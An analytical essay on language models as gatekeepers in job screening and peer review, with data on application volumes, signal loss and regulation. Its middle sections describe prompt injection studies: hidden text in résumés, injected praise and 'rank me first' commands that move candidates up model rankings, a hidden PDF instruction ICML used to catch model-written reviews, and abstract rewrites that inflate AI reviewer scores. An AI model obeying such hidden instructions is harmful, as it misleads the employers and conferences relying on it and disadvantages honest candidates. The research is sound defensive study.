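Few job applicants are attackers. Someone who has a model tidy a cover letter is usually telling the truth, and often does it because everyone else does. A spam filter tries to separate two kinds of mail, while an employer has to rank people who may all be acceptable. People also disagree more about applicants than about email. Cormack estimated that people seriously disagree about perhaps 3% of messages. For *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), researchers wrote 210 résumés for 14 Indian job advertisements. They started with résumés that had exactly the required qualifications, then added or removed some qualifications. Fifteen experts checked which résumés were suitable, and their average agreement was only 81%, although the researchers had designed the differences to be clear. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large.

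Making the gate stricter worked against spam, but it may do more harm when the gate screens applicants. Most applicants who change their behavior in response to the gate are qualified people or ordinary competitors, so a stricter gate mainly makes honest people work harder, as Milli and colleagues' model implies.

A language model that screens job applicants also gets much less feedback on its mistakes than a spam filter does. A mail user can correct the filter in a second, but an employer takes months to learn whether a new hire is any good and never learns how the people it rejected would have done. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that outside auditors lack a large collection of résumés that have a known correct ranking and were not in the models' training data. They propose a way to audit screening models without one.

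Vendors have had to find substitutes for the missing answers. Pymetrics trained each of its classifiers on game results from at least 50 people who already did the job, as examples of good candidates, and from random people in its database, as examples of bad ones. A classifier trained this way learns to identify people who resemble current staff. It can't learn that a different sort of person would have done the job better, because the good examples include no such person.

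Without learning which decisions were correct, an employer can't tell whether its hiring filter is getting worse. Researchers could measure how much Android malware classifiers declined only because antivirus products eventually labeled the apps. A hiring filter could decline just as much, and the employer would still receive a full shortlist. Quick policy changes are also less useful in hiring, because nobody can tell whether they helped.

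Applicants also get little feedback. A spammer can open a Gmail account, send a message to it and see whether it reaches the inbox. A rejected applicant hears nothing or gets a form letter, and can't tell whether the reason was a missing skill, the style of their cover letter or chance. Pagan and colleagues point out that a strong candidate who loses a place because of the writing tool will probably blame their own qualifications. The lack of feedback slows trial and error against the employer's screening, but it also encourages applicants to practice on public models and buy tools that promise to beat the screening. With little feedback on either side, a bad rule can last much longer in hiring than in email.

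### The duty to explain and correct

Mail providers can discard a message without telling anyone. The law is moving toward requiring disclosure for decisions about people's jobs, though more slowly than legislators first planned.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring systems as high-risk and gives people significantly affected by a decision based on such a system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late (European Parliament research service, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly bought time and left the law's real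 problems in place. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it presumably has little practical effect before the new date.

American rules vary by state. Illinois has had a law on AI in employment since January 1, 2026 (AI Law Tracker). Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). Its narrower replacement starts on January 1, 2027. Under the new law, a bank that uses AI to refuse a loan must disclose the AI, show the customer all the data it used, and offer a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). California's rules on automated decisions start the same day, but they apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

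Enforcement will probably start gently. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes Colorado's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants businesses to have at least another year to comply.

A required audit can also miss the bias it is meant to find. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and the city's guidance lets vendors pool data from several employers. Pymetrics' pooled figures looked acceptable under the usual American test, in which a group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. Its algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black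 applicants.

Explaining and correcting decisions costs money. Having a model judge 100,000 cover letters costs about $640 at the prices used earlier. If a tenth of the applicants asked for a review and each review took a recruiter five minutes, the reviews would cost about $20,800, more than thirty times as much. Employers would have an incentive to make reviews hard to request or to rush them.

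Reviews could also show employers some of their mistakes, because each successful appeal identifies a false positive, much as a mail user does by rescuing a message from quarantine. Explaining decisions would help people game the system, which is why Facebook hid its decisions from phishers. Hiding them makes sense when most of the people stopped are attackers, but an employer whose rejected applicants are mostly honest probably gains more from hearing about its mistakes than it loses by revealing how it decides.

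## What has happened where language models screen job applications?

The best measurements of language model gatekeepers so far come from hiring, because recruiting software records each application and its outcome. The most obvious change is that employers now receive far more applications than they did five years ago.

### More applications for each job

Several companies that sell recruiting software publish data from their customers. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) covers 109 million applications made through Ashby between January 2021 and March 2026. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) covers 161.8 million applications to 9,473 companies in the first eight months of 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports figures from a third company, Employ. In Britain, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2025) surveyed 155 employers of graduates and has figures going back to 1991.

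| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry | Applications per hire | 121 in early 2021 | 291 in early 2026 |
| Greenhouse | Applications per hire, US | 249 in January 2026 | 199 in August 2026 |
| HR Dive | Applications per job | 207 in 2024 | 258 in 2025 |
| ISE | Applications per graduate vacancy, UK | 38 in 2002/3, 86 in 2022/3 | 140 in 2024/5 |

The sources' figures differ partly because they cover different employers. Greenhouse's smallest customers received 474 applications per hire and its largest 171. The growth in applications per hire may have stopped for now. Ashby's figure peaked at 319 at the end of 2024, and Greenhouse's fell in 2026 because its customers hired 28% more people while applications stayed flat. Some of the rise in hiring may be seasonal.

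Language models explain only part of the growth. The British figure more than doubled in the two decades before ChatGPT could have had much effect, then rose from 86 to 140 in one year. *The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) lists several causes besides AI. Graduate vacancies fell by 8% in a year, application forms became simpler, and many employers dropped their academic requirements to reach a wider range of students. Employers also told ISE that candidates now apply first and decide later whether they want the job.

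AI makes it easier to apply for jobs in bulk. Fortune (2025) reports that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025. In Royle's *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform* (2026), Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, says that people can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to every job on Greenhouse. He calls the result an "AI doom loop", in which applicants who hear nothing send more applications, and employers who can't read them all use more AI to reject them.

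At the prices and wages used earlier, paying a person to read 291 cover letters costs about $300, while using a language model costs about $2. Of every 1,000 applications to Greenhouse's customers, 32 led to a first interview and five to a hire.

### How many employers screen with AI

Estimates of how many employers use AI or other automated systems in hiring range from about a quarter to nine in ten, depending on the question. SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting, with résumé screening and matching among the most common uses. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume Genius, which sells résumé software. In that poll, 79% used AI somewhere in hiring and 35% used it to screen or rank applications. The campaign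 group Privacy International cites an estimate of 90%, but that covers any automated system, including older ones that search for keywords.

None of these figures separates language models from other kinds of AI. The 35% figure comes closest to measuring AI as a gatekeeper, though Resume Genius has an interest in a high number. The share of applicants who face an AI gatekeeper is probably higher than the share of employers that use one, because large organizations receive more applications and are more likely to use AI. In SHRM's survey, 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of the smallest.

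The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, looked at how employers use these tools. Its *Key findings* describe scoring and ranking early in the process, before applicants deal with a person. Employers wanted both efficiency and meaningful human involvement, and the regulator found that these conflicted most noticeably when employers rejected people. Axios (2026) reports a survey in which only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't removing qualified candidates.

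### Tailored cover letters lost much of their value

The best evidence on the effects of applicants' use of AI comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off tasks and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied its coding jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal responded to the job post, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

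Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored (roughly the gap between an average proposal and one better than five in six) improved the worker's chances as much as a $26 lower price. This was a large advantage, since prices in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put in more effort wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job. The proposals worked as the costly signal that Spence described.

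After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had put in less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then asked what would happen to hiring if employers could learn nothing from proposals. They built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before language models, and removed the proposals, so that simulated employers saw only prices and characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the site.

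| Result of removing the signal | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | Up by less than 1% |

The most able workers lose out partly because visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, which leaves employers with little else to judge them by. More able workers also tend to have higher costs and ask for more money, so they lose out when employers choose mainly by price. Employers get weaker workers but pay less for them, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

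These numbers come from simulating a market under conditions nobody has observed, so they don't measure what AI has done to hiring. The simulation estimates the effect of losing the signal alone, with everything else as it was before language models. In reality, the same technology may help weaker programmers do better work, and employers can look for new evidence, for example by talking to more applicants.

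Cui and colleagues measured what employers did when the signal weakened. On April 19, 2023, without notice, Freelancer.com launched a button that writes a proposal for a given job. Only workers on the more expensive memberships could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers followed 5.8 million proposals for 114,244 jobs over eight months and compared workers with and without access. They measured tailoring by counting the keywords a proposal shared with the job post, a simpler method than Galdin and Silbert's.

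Workers who used the tool sent proposals that were 1.31 standard deviations better tailored, and those whose earlier proposals were the least tailored improved the most. Most sent the tool's text with little or no editing. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%, but that estimate did not hold up in all of the researchers' checks.

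Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and better-tailored proposals became slightly less likely to win an offer. The tool wrote only 17% of proposals, but the link weakened similarly among the rest. Employers who can't tell which proposals the tool wrote have to give less weight to tailoring in all of them, so people who still wrote their own lost some of the benefit of doing so. The decline appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. Part of it may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI released five weeks before the tool became available.

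Employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs there, became 22% stronger. If Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation is a poor guide to ability, employers gave up a fairly good signal for a weak one. The change also favors established workers over newcomers, as Qian and Yu's model predicts.

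Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion, prices or wages. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because the signal lost about half its strength in their data and all of it in the model, and a change in hiring as small as 1.5% would be easy to miss. The totals also don't show whether employers picked weaker workers than before.

Editing still provides a little of the old signal. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer revising the machine's draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average chance. Editing may not explain the whole difference, because workers may take more care over jobs that suit them.

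Of the resting points described earlier, these proposals best fit the one where the signal stops being informative.

### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants go further and add text to their résumés that screening software reads but a person can't see. Security researchers call this prompt injection when the software is a language model, because the applicant is adding to the model's input, or prompt. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found it in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés (about 1%) from hireEZ, a recruiting software company.

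The longer of their two collections covers mid-2019 to the end of 2025:

| Period | Share of résumés with hidden text |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2019 to end of 2023 | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| 2024 | About 1.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.67% |

The other collection, of more recent applicants, shows a similar decline in the share of manipulated résumés, from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues think that news coverage of prompt injection encouraged people to try it, and that applicants then grew more cautious as employers learned to look for it. The number of manipulated résumés still grew, because the total number grew faster than the share fell.

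More than 90% of the hidden text contained no command to the model. It listed skills, experience or phrases from the job description, much like the padding spammers added to their mail. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before language model screening was common, presumably to fool keyword searches. In Pu and Webb's terms, this looks more like coexistence than extinction, since the share has returned to its old level instead of falling to zero.

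Zhang and colleagues tested three ready-made detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text. The detectors did badly because they look mainly for commands, and a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills.

| Detector | Manipulated résumés caught, out of 100 | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 46% |

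DataSentinel caught most of the manipulated résumés only because it flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés. An employer who automatically rejected every flagged applicant would have turned away nearly everyone.

The researchers' own detector compares the text that software reads with what a person would see. A simple program does the first check and passes about 2% of résumés to a language model, which classifies the hidden text as deliberate or accidental, such as a leftover from a template. Because so few résumés reach the model, checking the whole collection cost about $20, while a more thorough method that showed a model every page would have cost $2,680. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the detector's flags were correct. From those checks, I estimate that it wrongly flagged roughly one honest résumé in 550.

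Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound. The hand checks suggest it is close to the true figure, because the cheap detector's false alarms roughly offset the cases it missed. However, neither method's miss rate is well known. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both methods had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 2% or 3% among the rest.

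Employers have an advantage over applicants who hide text. As with hidden text in spam, an employer can give the model only what a person would see, and the hidden text then has no effect. The evidence so far fits the outcome of low but persistent abuse, since the check is easy, a small share of applicants cheat and there is no sign that cheating is becoming the norm. The study didn't measure whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

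### When many applicants manipulate at once

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested how much such text can help. They wrote ten résumés for an IT support job and had a model rank them before and after adding a sentence to one. The sentence either praised the candidate without adding a qualification or told the model to rate the candidate above everyone else.

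When all ten candidates were equally qualified, the sentence moved a résumé up by this many places on average:

| Model that ranks | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Each of ten equally strong candidates should rank 5.5th on average, so manipulating a résumé can improve its average rank by at most 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 put the manipulated résumé at or near the top almost every time, so the average gain was close to that limit.

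Another test used a mixed pool of five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved a weaker candidate up by 6.5 places on average when the résumé contained the command. Such a candidate must have started around eighth and finished first or second, ahead of nearly all the stronger ones. With praise alone the average gain was 3 places, and praise made no difference to where GPT-4o-mini ranked weaker candidates.

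The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it was close to zero once about eight in ten résumés contained the sentence. Much of the decline comes from candidates competing for a fixed number of places. Suppose *k* of ten equal résumés contain the sentence and the model ranks all of those above the rest. Each manipulator then gains (10 − *k*)/2 places on average, and each honest candidate loses *k*/2.

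| Résumés with the sentence | Average gain for manipulators | Average loss for honest candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | None left |

In this example, the trick stops helping the candidates who use it just when leaving it out hurts a candidate most, so a useless signal can survive. The real decline seems to have been steeper than in the example, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have started to give less weight to a claim that nearly everyone made. Honest candidates would then have lost less, but Baxi and colleagues did not study what happened to them.

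Zhang and colleagues' figure of 1% puts real applicants near the top of the table, where the trick helps most. But Baxi and colleagues' results may not transfer well, because they tested one job, pools of ten and two models, one of them a small model from 2024. Real hidden text mostly adds qualifications, while theirs added only praise or a command. The models could also read their manipulated sentence directly, whereas an employer who checks for hidden text would have caught most real attempts.

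### The same CV with different scores

A language model that screens applications can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. In January and February 2026, Privacy International signed up for free trials of two recruiting platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied for its own invented vacancies. *Humanless Resources* describes the results. According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), it reused the job descriptions from its past vacancies for a legal officer and a technologist, posting each one ten times. Ten invented candidates with the same CV then applied, one to each copy.

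Talenteria scored identical legal officer CVs between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and identical technologist CVs between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of ten technologists the same 28% match. When Privacy International set Talenteria to reject anyone below 6, the same legal officer could score above or below the cutoff. Talenteria also applied the cutoff inconsistently, rejecting two technologists who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and leaving a legal officer who had scored 7 without a decision.

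AI-written CVs did better than human-written ones on both platforms despite obvious gaps, such as a placeholder where one CV should have given the degree and university. ChatGPT wrote them from the job descriptions, so they repeated the employer's phrases. This fits the finding by Pagan and colleagues that models reward similarity to the advertisement. The result doesn't prove that the platforms prefer machine writing as such, since the AI versions also had different content.

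Talenteria's interview tool had the same problem. A synthetic interviewer asked set questions, and testers gave identical scripted answers in 16 sessions, but the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0.

This was a small test of two products, with no human recruiters for comparison. Talenteria (2026) replied that AI scoring may vary somewhat, that qualified people may also weigh the same CV differently, and that it was hard to comment on the results without the underlying data. It has since moved to a newer model and now lets recruiters override the score. Manatal did not reply.

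Employers could reduce this randomness by scoring each CV several times, as Liu and colleagues do with social media posts. A spread of 1.73 points over ten scores suggests a standard deviation of about 0.56, if the scores vary like ordinary random errors. Averaging five scores would reduce that to about 0.25 and cost a few cents per applicant. It would not fix a consistent preference for phrases from the job advertisement.

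Randomness in screening also favors people who apply more often. A weak candidate who passes a noisy screen 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten such screens. Tyler reports that candidates now send duplicate applications for several roles at one organization. A noisy screen therefore gives applicants another reason to send the bulk applications that led employers to install it.

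### What employers check now

Employers have started to move their checks to places where AI is less help. ISE found that 79% of the British employers it surveyed were redesigning or reviewing their recruitment because applicants use AI. Some now set online tests before anyone watches a video, and use an automatic cutoff to decide who continues. Others have dropped recorded video interviews because candidates read out AI-written answers, and have brought back live interviews earlier in the process. This is an example of displacement, since applicants moved their use of AI from the cover letter to the video when employers started to rely on the video.

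Other measures ration applications. Some employers close vacancies early, which Tyler notes is hard on candidates who need more time. Greenhouse lets each job seeker mark one job a month, across all the employers on its platform, as a "dream job". Marking a job takes no effort, but it uses up the applicant's only mark for that month, and a language model can't change that. Chait told Royle that people had sent nearly half a million such applications and that employers hired those applicants at about five times the usual rate. That overstates the effect of the mark itself, because people probably choose jobs that suit them well. The system also works only if Greenhouse can tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

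Greenhouse has also bought a company that makes AI voice interviews, so that every applicant can have one. Chait expects this to discourage bulk applications, because a person who applies to thousands of jobs would have to sit thousands of interviews. The interviews would work like a CAPTCHA, and could likewise become less effective if software learns to complete them. They would also burden honest applicants. Axios reports that 63% of American applicants have already had an interview with an AI system, and that 38% have abandoned an application because it included one.

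Meanwhile, employers are spending more time interviewing. Ashby's customers interviewed 17.6 applicants for each technical hire in early 2026, up from 11.6 in 2021, and spent 23.3 hours on those interviews, up from 18. Some of the increase may reflect a weaker job market, in which employers can be choosier. A live interview is still the kind of supervised test favored in Vaccari's model.

There is less sign that employers outside freelancing are retreating to people they already know. Gem's *Benchmarks Report 2026* (2026) shows that 46% of the hires whom recruiters had approached first were already in the employer's records, up from 26% in 2021. But at Ashby's customers, such approaches produced only about 17% of hires in early 2026, and referrals produced about the same share. Direct applicants made up 52%, up from 38% in early 2021.

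## What has happened where language models review papers and proposals?

Scientific journals, conferences and research funders also receive more than they can read, but their gatekeepers are mostly volunteers. In peer review, other researchers in the field read a paper or grant proposal and recommend whether to accept it. They spent about 100 million unpaid hours on this in 2020, according to *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The Web of Science, a large index of journals, added 2.53 million new studies in 2024, 48% more than in 2015.

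AI research, where the leading outlets are annual conferences, has grown especially fast. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these conferences, AAAI, received more than 30,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. AAAI needed over 28,000 people to assess them, nearly three times as many as before. At ICLR, another of these conferences, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each (ICLR, 2026). Many reviewers also submit papers to the same conference.

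Authors and reviewers both use language models. Authors are usually allowed to use them for help with writing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text detector classified 21% of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as written entirely by AI. Such detectors make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain.

Conferences disagree about whether reviewers may use language models. NeurIPS 2025 prohibited it for the main reviewing tasks. ICLR 2026 allowed it but required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of models, and rejected papers whose authors had used one extensively without saying so. ICML 2026 had two sets of rules, and AAAI had an AI system write reviews.

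### An AI review beside the human ones

Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI 2026 received one AI review. The system examined each paper in five passes, on its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check the mathematics and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

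The AI review carried a label, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. Afterwards, Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. These are the differences they reported for eight of the nine:

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
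| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasizing minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Containing technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The survey measured only the opinions of people who chose to answer it. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. About 47% of the committee members who answered thought the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The AI at AAAI was therefore more of an adviser than a gatekeeper, and authors had little reason to tailor their papers to it.

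### Catching reviewers who broke a promise

ICML asked its reviewers which of two policies on language models they preferred. Under its *LLM Policy*, Policy A banned the models at every stage of reviewing, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organizers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

They then checked whether those people kept their word. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they hid an instruction in each paper's PDF. It told any model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a given pair had less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of being drawn. A review that contained its paper's pair had almost certainly come from a model.

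The check caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. The organizers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person who had agreed to review in return for each paper's consideration had broken the rule. ICML also removed 51 people as reviewers because they had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

The check worked partly because it made almost no false accusations. An ordinary text detector does badly when violations are rare, as they were here. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews. If half of them fell under Policy A, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews would have produced about 400 false accusations. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false flag at 1 in 10,000, and a person looked at every flagged review. The penalty was also hard to recover from. A spammer can replace a blocked domain in minutes,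 but a rejected paper may represent months of work, including that of co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

The check would probably work again but catch fewer people. It caught 506 people even though news of it was public for almost the whole review period, so some reviewers are careless enough to fall for a trick they could have read about. Mason's SpamAssassin rule lasted for a similar reason. But Agarwal and colleagues admit that the check is easy to evade, since a reviewer can remove the instruction or reword the model's answer. The 497 rejections have probably also made reviewers more careful.

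It also relies on models following hidden instructions, a weakness that developers are trying to fix. In the organizers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A model that learns to ignore hidden text from applicants will probably ignore it from a conference too.

This case looks most like low but persistent abuse, although nobody knows how many violations the check missed. The check could catch only people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its answer nearly unchanged.

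### Revising papers to please an AI reviewer

If AI reviews start to influence decisions, authors can test their drafts on a model before they submit, as job applicants can. Two experiments measured how much authors would gain from doing this.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 papers on language technology, about a third of them rejected. A model reviewed each paper and scored it from 1 to 5, then edited the paper in response to its own review. The researchers repeated this ten times under three sets of instructions. For comparison, they also had the model review the unedited papers again.

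| Treatment of the paper | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Edits with no explicit ban on larger changes | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Any edit, even invented evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

In the paper's headline result, cosmetic edits raised the scores of 36% of papers, but the scores of 27% rose without any edits because the model's scores vary from one review to the next. A better measure of the benefit is the share of papers whose scores rose minus the share whose scores fell. This difference was 14 percentage points with cosmetic edits and about zero without edits. The effect was small overall but larger for rejected papers, whose scores rose in 42% of cases and fell in 19%.

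Letting the model invent evidence helped less than Hatzel and colleagues had expected. The model mostly added details about methods instead of making up results, and they suspect that some of these additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

The second experiment changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a conference paper. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI, and 20 published journal papers. They had a model reword each abstract in several ways and kept the version that an AI reviewer rated highest. To allow for random variation, they collected eight AI reviews of each paper before and after the change, and counted a success only if the improvement was statistically significant.

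The best of three rewording strategies succeeded for about 38% of the conference papers, compared with at most about 15% by chance alone. The successful papers gained 1.31 points on a ten-point scale from one AI reviewer, Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.88 from another, GPT-5.4 Mini. The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones. For the journal papers, it was only 20% with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4 Mini, perhaps because those papers are much longer, so the abstract is a smaller part of them.

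Rewording an abstract took about five minutes and $1. The rewording also worked, though less often, when a different model did the reviewing, so an author would not need to know which model a conference used.

Neither experiment tested whether human reviewers' scores would change too. Li and colleagues assumed that experts would judge the reworded papers to be about as good as the originals, and they edited only the abstracts to make this plausible. But human reviewers also read abstracts, and a better one may impress them. There is some evidence that the rewording misled the AI reviewers, because their scores for soundness and contribution rose more than their scores for presentation, although the research had not changed. To find out whether people are harder to influence, researchers would have to give both versions of many papers to human reviewers.

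### The case for stopping until the systems are tested

Baumann and colleagues argue that conferences should not have AI systems write reviews until researchers have tested those systems properly. At a minimum, they say, AI reviews must keep the variety of views that several human reviewers provide, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. They conclude that current systems meet neither condition.

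Researchers had a model rewrite 60 ICLR papers once each, at about 25 cents per paper, which raised the scores AI reviewers gave by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. They also found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, and that AI reviewers reused the same questions for very different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the actual ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

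Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their correlation with human scores was only 0.15. Human scores were also better at predicting which papers ICLR accepted. When a random accepted paper was compared with a random rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Part of that gap is probably because most papers had several human reviews but only one or two AI reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

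Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021, one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues reply that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while models tend to make the same ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan found this problem with firms that use the same hiring algorithm.

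Their evidence is stronger against AI scores than against AI comments. Scores are also hard to compare between models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of twelve models on 898 papers, in which most of the models overrated weak papers. On papers from ICLR 2025, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores that averaged 1.8 points above those of human reviewers, while GPT-5.4's averaged about half a point below. With some models, hidden instructions could still raise low-scoring papers to the level of acceptance.

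AAAI avoided most of these problems by asking the model for comments but no score. Authors gain little by pleasing a reviewer that has no vote, and a human can check whether the technical errors it reports are real. The comments could still sway people who are too busy to check them. Two conferences are now testing AI in peer review more carefully. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and senior members judge the results without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP 2026 shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to their human reviewers, and asks how accurate the reviews are.

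If conferences did give AI scores weight in decisions, the scores would probably move toward being uninformative, because every author could easily raise them. The 21% of ICLR reviews that seem to be entirely AI-generated may also be a step toward the cursory reviewing in Liu and colleagues' model of authors and reviewers. There is no evidence yet that these reviews are causing careful reviewers to give up.

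### Limits on papers per person

Some institutions have responded to the growth in submissions by limiting how much each person can submit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the paper-sharing site arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

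arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the author cap, and submissions might have been even higher without it.

The cap was never likely to cut the total by much, because it restricts only the heaviest submitters. If 21,076 people each sent two papers, arXiv would receive as many as it did in October and nobody would exceed the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that co-authors can easily avoid the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. Rejected submissions count toward the limit, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), which should discourage people from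 sending in papers just to see whether they pass.

arXiv also penalizes careless senders. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a note from the model asking the author to fill in real numbers. Like the ICML check, this should produce few false positives but catch only careless people.

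ICML tried to discourage authors from submitting many papers without capping the number. If an author submits several papers on related topics, each must cite and discuss the others, so reviewers can see when someone has split one result into many papers. The organizers may reject papers that break this rule.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, adopted a stricter limit than arXiv's a year earlier. Since September 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had let some researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It expected the limit to affect relatively few people, since few had been averaging more than six applications a year. The limit also covers applications with several lead researchers, which makes it harder for colleagues to get around it by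 taking turns.

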